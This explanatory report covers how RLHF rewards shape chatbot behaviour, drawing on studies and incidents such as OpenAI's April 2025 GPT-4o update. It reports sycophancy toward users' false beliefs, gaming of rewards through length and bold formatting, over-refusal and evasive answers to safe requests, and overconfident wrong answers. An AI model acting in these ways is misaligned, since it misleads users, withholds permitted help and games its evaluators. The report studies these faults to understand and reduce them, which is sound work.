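Flattery is a harder case than a misspelt summary, because readers may like the result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. From the formula for the optimal policy, they prove that training makes endorsement more common on a given prompt exactly when

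average of exp(reward / β) over endorsing answers > average of exp(reward / β) over the other answers.

Both averages are over the reference model's answers. (The paper's β is 1/β here.) The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that endorse the false belief. If the model almost never endorses it, training changes that share very little.

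When the KL penalty is strong, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. With a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring answers count for more, and training can favor the kind of answer with the lower average. Suppose half of the reference model's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user. Nine tenths of these score 0.5, and the remaining tenth are unusually persuasive and score 2. Agreeing answers average only 0.65, so light training discourages them: with β at 1, their share falls from 50% to 45%. With β at 0.5 it is 52%, and with β at 0.1 it is above 99%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained policy would conclude that the reward model was safe to use.

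The same paper traces the difference in average reward to the log-odds that labellers choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, averaged over such pairs. Agreeing answers can win most of these comparisons and still get a lower average reward if labellers usually prefer them only slightly but occasionally strongly prefer the correcting answer. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the labels.

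Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or, after a first answer, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and several public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

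They then applied best-of-n sampling to answers from an ordinary fine-tuned model. Drawing more answers made the selected one more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The result is more convincing because the researchers had sorted the prompts using a different model's answers. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

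The correction therefore earned the higher reward on most of these prompts. Whether a policy becomes more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts and how hard it trains against the reward. That could be one reason Sharma and colleagues found less sycophancy with best-of-n sampling but more of some kinds during reinforcement learning. The 30% to 40% figure is probably not a good estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers told the model which side to take, and its answers may not resemble what a policy would write without that instruction.

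### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published two explanations within the week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward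 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights, but invented ones show how easily this can happen. Suppose the main reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs reward adds 0.5. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14 points. If the main reward has 50%, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.10. With β at 0.1 and flattery in 10% of the reference model's answers, the optimal policy flatters 3% of the time in the first case and 23% in the second, although neither reward has changed.

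Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of the evaluations it required for a release measured it. OpenAI released the new version despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well. It has since called this the wrong decision.

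The A/B test was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a policy that has learned to flatter will do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training. The testers who felt uneasy were the only people in the process judging by a different standard.

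By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before every conversation), and over the next day or so it restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

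This is the best-known case of a reward for user approval going wrong in a product, but the causal claim is fairly tentative. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. It published no experiment in which it removed only that reward and retrained the model.

### A reward for one personality, and goblins everywhere

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose again with GPT-5.4.

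ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin." The word was therefore nearly 80 times as common per response with the Nerdy setting as without it. The setting's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

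OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by almost the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this, because in the formula a bonus on one prompt has no effect on another. A real policy uses the same network for every prompt, so a habit it learns in one setting can spread to others.

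The habit also passed from one model to the next. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This reuse changes the starting point for the next round of training. With a half-point bonus and β at 0.5, one round of training takes a feature from 10% of answers to 23%. If those answers shape the next reference model and the same reward applies again, the share rises to 45%, and after a third round to 69%.

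OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction about them to Codex, its programming tool.

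## Longer and more formatted answers

Writing long answers is a much more common habit than mentioning goblins, and length is easy to measure. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused phrases such as the reminder that it was a language model. OpenAI blamed overoptimisation and the rankings its trainers gave, because trainers "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

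OpenAI gave no figures, so its statement doesn't show how much of the improvement from training was just longer answers, or whether the extra words were useful.

### How much of the gain came with length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three public collections of preference pairs. In WebGPT, human labellers compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the answer with more upvotes on a technical forum counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the instructions it was given determined which one was labelled worse, without any comparison of the answers themselves.

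To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Suppose that before training, half the answers are short and score 0, and half are long and score 1. After training, 90% are long, and answers of either length score 0.1 more than before. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.0, but only a fifth of that increase comes from higher scores at the same length. The rest comes from the shift to longer answers.

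The table shows this equal-length share for the real models. The win rates compare each model with itself before PPO, using AI judges in place of people.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length as the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
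| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for 85% of the gain. On Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy could gain less by making them longer.

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

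1 − |length / target − 1|.

An answer of the target length scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. The targets ranged from 120 to 250 tokens. AI judges rated models trained on this score about as highly as models trained with a real reward model.

The researchers acknowledge that AI judges often favour long answers, but that can't fully explain why the length reward worked. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave longer answers than the length reward did, but these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty also made answers on those two datasets longer but less successful. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to describe things in more detail to reach the target length. If so, rewarding length can make a terse model more informative. Still, the reward models did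 no better than the length reward, even though they had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons.

The labels only slightly favoured longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, so length alone could account for about half of the variation in scores. On most training pairs, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When they were confident and wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher.

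### A few hundred pairs can teach a liking for bold text

A preference for formatting also passes from labels to answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Lists appeared in 39% of winning answers and 32% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%. These are raw averages over more than 70 models, so part of the difference may come from better models using more formatting.

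The researchers also removed individual features, such as bold text, from answers and had reward models score both versions. One public reward model, FsfairX, scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of 200 pairs. Its training data was much less lopsided, with bold text in 2.4% of the chosen answers and 1.7% of the rejected ones. Emojis were slightly more common in the rejected answers, and the reward model scored the version with emojis higher only 15% of the time. These percentages measure how often the version with the feature scored higher, not by how much.

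To see how little data it takes to create such a bias, Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They did not run this experiment for emojis.

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
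|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% is at most about 500. Zhang and colleagues see the 57.5% in the first row as evidence that deleting the examples doesn't fully remove a bias, but with 200 test pairs, that figure is only about two standard errors from 50%.

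So few added pairs were probably enough because the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting, and nothing else in the data contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, some plain answers beat formatted ones, so shifting the reward model would presumably take more pairs.

The researchers then used a reward model trained with both kinds of added pairs to choose and train answers. With best-of-n sampling from a chat model that already used a lot of formatting, going from one draw to 256 raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training moved a plainer model much further:

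| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27% |
| DPO, one round | 4% | 45% |
| DPO, three rounds | 27% | 56% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% |

Three rounds of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100. All three methods used the same number of scores from the reward model, but the last two kept scoring new answers as the policy changed. Each step toward bold text therefore produced more answers with bold text to reinforce. The three-round version also updated the reference model after every round, which lets the same bonus apply again, as it did with the goblins.

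The online results don't include a run with a clean reward model, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the added pairs. A comparison with another team's model suggests that ordinary preference data can also cause an increase. That team started with the same plain model and trained it against a reward model that had learned from more preference data, all of it unaltered. The resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of answers.

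Meanwhile, the three-round model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, rose from 10% to 33% even after a correction for length. A developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the training had clearly worked.

### How rankings rewarded the same tastes

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each of its answers with one from a fixed baseline model. Longer answers tended to win, so developers could climb the ranking by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by fitting a regression that predicts GPT-4's verdict from several variables, including the difference in length, and then calculating the prediction with that difference set to zero.

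For example, if a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.5 to longer answers, subtracting it leaves corrected log-odds of about −0.09, and the win rate falls to 48%.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, so the corrected ranking better predicts what human voters like. This does not show that it measures usefulness better, because those voters also favoured longer answers, though probably less strongly than GPT-4 did. In data from Zhang and colleagues, the answers GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer on average than the ones it rejected, compared with 20% for human voters.

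The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes far more than the baseline, the corrected win rate is a guess at how the model would do with short answers, which it never gave.

Chatbot Arena had the same problem with human voters. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site adjusted for it. The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one strength per language model in place of one score per answer. Style control adds another term:

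P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference).

The regression estimates γ from the votes, along with the strengths. For length, the style difference starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then rescales. An answer of 520 tokens therefore counts as hardly longer than one of 500, while 40 tokens counts as much longer than 20. LMSYS also included the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, each with its own γ.

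Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the others. If one unit is a standard deviation, the usual choice, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. This is what the adjustment did to some of the rankings (models can share a rank):

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
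|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini's high rank surprised people because it is a small, cheap model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and notes that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style therefore explains only part of GPT-4o-mini's success. It is also hard to say which part of its style mattered. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so when the regression leaves out length, it attributes some of the effect of length to formatting, and the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

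The operators have since extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues), because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for style. But these adjustments cover only the features that their designers chose to measure.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) warns that benchmarks become easier to distort as the field relies on them more. A case from April 2025 showed how a developer can target voters' preferences directly. The operators of Chatbot Arena said that Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also added the publicly released version to the ranking and tightened their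 rules.

### Is style part of quality?

People who ask how to assemble a bookshelf probably want numbered steps, and a beginner may need a longer explanation than an expert. The Arena's voters were also judging answers to their own questions, so if they preferred the longer answer, it is not clear that a statistical adjustment should override their choice.

LMSYS concedes part of this objection. It notes that explaining the reasoning behind an answer may make the answer both longer and more accurate. The regression can't separate the two effects, so it may attribute some of the benefit of accuracy to length and underrate a model that reasons carefully. Arena, as the site is now called, gives the same warning about positive tone. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched its default ranking of search-based models to the unadjusted method in August 2025 because style affected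 votes differently for those models.

Voters may still be rewarding the content that usually comes with length, rather than length itself. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, people usually didn't prefer the longer version. They did prefer more structure, so there is a better case for rewarding formatting than for rewarding length.

Singhal and colleagues also found a case where shorter answers were better. They balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model and policy on what remained. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 257 with the original data, and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. Balancing didn't work on every dataset. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so it may have learned little from those labels apart from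 length. On RLCD, its scores still followed length closely.

Even if every voter's preference for lists is reasonable, training can make a policy overuse them. Someone who likes a list for assembly instructions may not want one when asking whether to take a job. But if the reward model gives every list a bonus, the policy will learn to use lists for both. Zhang and colleagues also note that a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for the category of a news headline. Both answers were "Arts & Culture", and the preferred one was in bold.

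High win rates are also weak evidence of substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and finds no correlation. Human voters might do better, but the result makes it hard to defend verbose answers just by saying that AI judges prefer them.

### Telling detail from padding

The equal-length comparison by Singhal and colleagues shows how much reward came with length, but a policy that adds useful facts and one that adds filler could produce the same result. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary either length or content while holding the other fixed. If readers prefer the longer of two versions with the same facts, the extra words probably make it clearer. The extra words are padding if readers prefer the shorter version or can't tell what the longer one adds.

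Another approach is to count the points a reader can use. The useful reply about bread dough near the start of this report makes about five of them in 26 words: the dough can probably be saved, it needs a warmer place, it needs another hour, no rise after that means the yeast is dead, and fresh yeast in warm water can fix it. That is about 5 words per point, while the padded reply takes 40 words to make one.

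By itself, this measure would favour overly terse answers, and it could also reward correct facts that nobody asked for. A fairer test would be to list what the reader needs to know, check how much of it each answer covers, and compare word counts only between answers with similar coverage. The list would have to depend on the reader, since an experienced baker doesn't need to be told how to use yeast.

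*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes a similar distinction for AI judges, splitting a win rate into "desirability", which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. A reader may still need only a small part of that information.

Subtracting points for length during training isn't a safe substitute for such measures. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty made a small model's answers shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

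Style-controlled rankings can't show whether chatbots are becoming wordier overall, because they use only the relative difference in style between two answers. If every model doubled the length of its answers and people voted as before, the relative differences and the ranks would stay the same. Detecting that change would require asking each new generation of models the same questions and counting the words each model uses to cover the same points.

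## Evasive and hedged answers

Reward models can also give higher scores to answers that evade the question or hedge too much, but some reward overconfident answers instead.

### Why refusing can be the safest way to score

If labellers compare two answers only for harm, "I can't answer that" beats any answer that seems risky and at worst ties with one that seems equally harmless, because it contains nothing that could hurt anyone. A useful answer has to say something specific, and any specific detail might give a cautious labeller a reason to object.

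Refusing is also easy to learn, because the policy can reuse one stock refusal and only has to learn which requests sound dangerous. Answering a sensitive question well takes knowledge and tact, and each question needs a different answer.

Developers normally reward helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the outcome depends on how the two are weighted. For example, a user might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The table shows three possible answers with invented scores out of 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness, combined as w × harmlessness + (1 − w) × helpfulness.

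| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't answer that" | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Names the mixtures and explains how to stay safe | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Names the mixtures without any warning | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Compared with the careful answer, the refusal gains 3 points for harmlessness and loses 8 for helpfulness. It wins when 3w > 8(1 − w), or when w is above 0.73. If nervous labellers gave the careful answer only 4 for harmlessness, the refusal would win at any w above 0.57. If they gave it a 10, the refusal could never win, and would tie only if helpfulness had zero weight. How evasive the policy becomes therefore depends partly on whether evaluators can recognise a careful answer as safe.

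### Anthropic's 2022 assistant

For Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Bai and colleagues collected a core dataset of 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. In the harm comparisons, workers picked the more harmful reply, and the reward model learned to score the other one higher.

Choosing the worse reply let workers push a bad conversation as far as it would go, which suited other research at the company. It also avoided a confusion in early versions of the task, when workers had to provoke harmful replies and then choose the least harmful one. But each conversation continued from the worse reply, so after the first turn the data had few examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request. The reward model could learn what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply would be.

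Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the policies recommended therapy or professional help. The team concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's scores on provocative prompts were already near the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while its scores on ordinary requests were well within that range. The researchers think a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on the provocative prompts.

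The two sets of labels also conflicted. A reward model trained only on the harm comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations, so it must have learned to score unhelpful replies higher. Training on both sets mostly solved this, especially for large reward models. When the researchers made the harm labels count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion).

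Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both sets may first classify the conversation it is scoring. If so, there is no single w. The reward model scores responses almost entirely on harm when a prompt resembles an attack, and almost entirely on helpfulness when it doesn't. That could explain the overreactions, because an innocent question about a sensitive subject can look like an attack.

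Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. The later assistant still declined to say who the most beautiful person is, saying it had no opinions on subjective matters. When someone asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it again disclaimed any opinion but described US law and public attitudes. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" model that would explain its objections to a harmful request and perhaps talk the person out of it. They planned to collect comparisons in which workers chose the best reply instead of the worst.

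In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with PPO on safety preferences alone, then used a separate reward model to score how helpful its answers were. The average helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. The spread of the scores also fell, from 3.49 to 1.25, as one would expect if the policy was giving nearly everyone the same refusal. These refusals brought only a modest gain in safety, with the trained policy winning about 60% of safety comparisons against the original when GPT-4 was the judge.

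The researchers blame the use of a single score for each answer, which doesn't show which words were at fault. They instead trained a model to turn rejected answers into chosen ones, and rewarded each token of the policy's answer according to whether it matched that model's output. With this reward, helpfulness fell only to −4.03 and the policy won 81% of the safety comparisons. Other models, not people, judged both helpfulness and safety, and the helpfulness scorer may have given refusals especially low scores. On a more general test of chat quality, the score of the policy trained in the ordinary way fell less sharply, from 5.81 to 5.23 out of 10.

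### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train an assistant that would turn down harmful requests without being evasive. They say that Anthropic's earlier assistant was evasive because workers had rewarded evasive replies. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving such replies for the rest of the conversation.

Their method replaces human judgements of harm with a language model's, guided by a short list of principles called a constitution. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an invented app. The rewritten answer advises against this because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.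 The researchers fine-tuned a model on rewritten answers like this one.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model picked the better one according to one of 16 principles. This produced about 183,000 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained the policy against it.

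They report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", but give no count. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers also judged it less harmful than assistants trained on human labels alone. It is hard to tell which part of the method made the difference, because the rewritten answers were already rarely evasive, so the policy had learned to explain its objections before reinforcement learning began.

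Training for too long led to another case of Goodhart's law, with comforting phrases instead of refusals as the stock answer. The policy became too harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no and explained why, but then reassured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were.

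The researchers reduced the problem partly by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. They also trained the reward model on the AI judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no choices. When the judge reasoned step by step, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. As a result, the reward model was never trained toward a score gap of more than about 0.41.

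### The same answers under new instructions

For the tests that compared the finished assistants, Bai and colleagues gave workers a new instruction to choose the more thoughtful and transparent reply over the more evasive one when both were equally harmless. But the assistants trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm still learned from the older comparisons, which probably favoured evasion.

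These assistants' harmlessness ratings fell later in training. The researchers suspect that the assistants were becoming more evasive, which workers now penalised. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, a form of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

The instruction could change the ratings considerably. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, an early version of an assistant is matched against a later one that always refuses. In 30 of them, the early version says something harmful and the refusal wins. In the other 70, the early version harmlessly explains its objection. If workers judge only harm, they might split those 70 evenly, and the later version wins 65 of the 100. If they prefer explanations, it might win only 7 of the 70, or 37 in total. With the same answers, the later version's rating would fall from 108 points above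 the early version's to 92 points below it.

A separate measurement supports the researchers' explanation. They had a model predict how harmful each answer was on its own, on a scale from 0 to 4. By this measure, the assistants trained on both kinds of human label became less harmful as training went on, even while their harmlessness ratings in comparison tests fell. The researchers warn that the model's scores may not be well calibrated. The comparison tests also used workers from a different company, so the new instruction may not be the only reason the ratings fell.

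### Why InstructGPT hedged

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's reward model learned to favour hedging partly because, as mentioned earlier, they had told labellers to reward humility.

One of their examples is the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers think the pumpkin would probably explode. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. It mentioned some likely outcomes only at the end, and the last of these was "completely obliterating it".

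Most of this answer is defensible, so a labeller told to reward humility would have had some reason to approve of it. If labellers choose cautious answers to hard medical questions, the reward model may also learn to reward caution in answers about pumpkins.

Hedging can also make a silly question look like an open one. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT said there was no clear answer but "many theories", and described several, attributing some to experts. Ouyang and colleagues mainly blame a lack of training prompts with false premises. They suggest that deliberately collecting prompts that cause such mistakes could greatly reduce both the acceptance of false premises and the hedging. They picked these prompts to illustrate the faults and didn't measure how common the faults were. They also didn't train a second model with different labelling instructions,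 so their explanation for the hedging is plausible but untested.

### Reward models that penalise doubt

Other reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Even the reward model from the project that produced Anthropic's evasive assistant did so in one case. Bai and colleagues gave it two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One said "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer" and suggested using Google. The other was long and well written, but it wrongly said there are 270 electors in total and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes to win. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model scored the second answer much higher.

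The researchers point out that the reward model had trained only on answers written by models, so the answers in this test may have been unfamiliar to it. But in all three of its confident mistakes, it scored a sophisticated but misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. The project's labels may have encouraged this, since workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

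Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested the preference more directly. They used a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, to score answers to questions about capital cities that were worded with different phrases, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements of certainty 0.82 and statements of doubt −1.86. The gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful wording corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time.

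The labels don't justify such a large gap. Zhou and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones in the reward model's training datasets. In direct comparisons, labellers chose the doubtful text about 9% less often than plain text. Even a split of 55 to 45 would correspond to a score gap of only 0.2. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated people's preference, though they may object to doubt more when the question is about a capital city than in general.

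Labellers also slightly preferred plain text to expressions of certainty like "I'm certain". But readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of an AI system's answers to difficult questions about capitals, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on both plain and explicitly confident answers nearly 90% of the time, and looked up about 90% of the answers that expressed doubt.

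This means that a hedge can be one of the most useful parts of an answer. In another version of the experiment, participants saw the full answers and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. When the system sounded doubtful only about its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. For a second group, the system sounded confident about five wrong answers among the first 20. This group made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% in the remaining 30, even though the system's confidence was accurate again by then. For a third group, the system sounded doubtful about five correct answers. This group made the right decision 66% of the time at first and 98% later. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that unjustified confidence harms people's decisions for longer than unjustified doubt does.

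A reward model that penalises all hedging makes the policy less likely to warn readers when its answers may be wrong, but if all hedging is rewarded, readers learn to ignore the warnings. Zhou and colleagues found signs of the first problem in models from 2023. When prompted to include a confidence level in their answers, base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Across the nine chat and instruction-following models tested, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

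One of the RLHF models in that comparison was text-davinci-003, which, like InstructGPT, came from OpenAI. The test used multiple-choice exam questions, whereas the question about a cannonball and a pumpkin was open-ended. A model may sound too sure when choosing from four options and still hedge too much in open-ended answers.

Reward models still penalise expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the top model in a major ranking at the time. Using questions with known answers, they compared scores for "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Ideally, the direct correct answer would score highest, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer. All five models preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged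 wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

Stated confidence can matter in the same way. Leng and colleagues added different confidence ratings to the same answers and found that reward models' scores didn't reliably follow whether an answer was right. Reward models may still contain some useful information about their own reliability. When Fein and colleagues, building on that work, removed the signal for hedging from the models' internal activity, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly.

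Users who compare chatbots on public ranking sites also tend to dislike refusals, since they ask questions because they want answers. Claude seems to have lost votes to GPT-4o-mini in Chatbot Arena because it refused slightly more often, and reward models trained on users' choices usually scored the more compliant answer higher and had to memorise the exceptions. Anthropic's workers, however, were trying to provoke harm and judged replies only on harmfulness, and OpenAI had told its labellers to value humility. Whether training makes a policy more evasive or more confident therefore depends on who judges its answers and on their instructions.

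### From refusals to safe completions

Over-refusal means refusing a request that is safe to answer. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) measures it with 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. A fixed list like this becomes less informative once developers know it, because a policy can learn to answer the Python question and still refuse an equally innocent one that isn't on the list.

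Some models still refuse harmless requests, according to the 2026 survey of multimodal reward hacking mentioned earlier, but developers have changed how they train models to handle sensitive requests. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the approach the company introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models learned to either comply or refuse based on the user's request. This works poorly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker, because a general answer may be fine even if detailed instructions wouldn't be.

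The newer training scores the answer instead. It penalises answers that break OpenAI's safety policies, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A refusal can get some of that reward if it explains the objection and offers a safe alternative. OpenAI reports that this made its models safer and more helpful, particularly on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, but it ran the tests itself.

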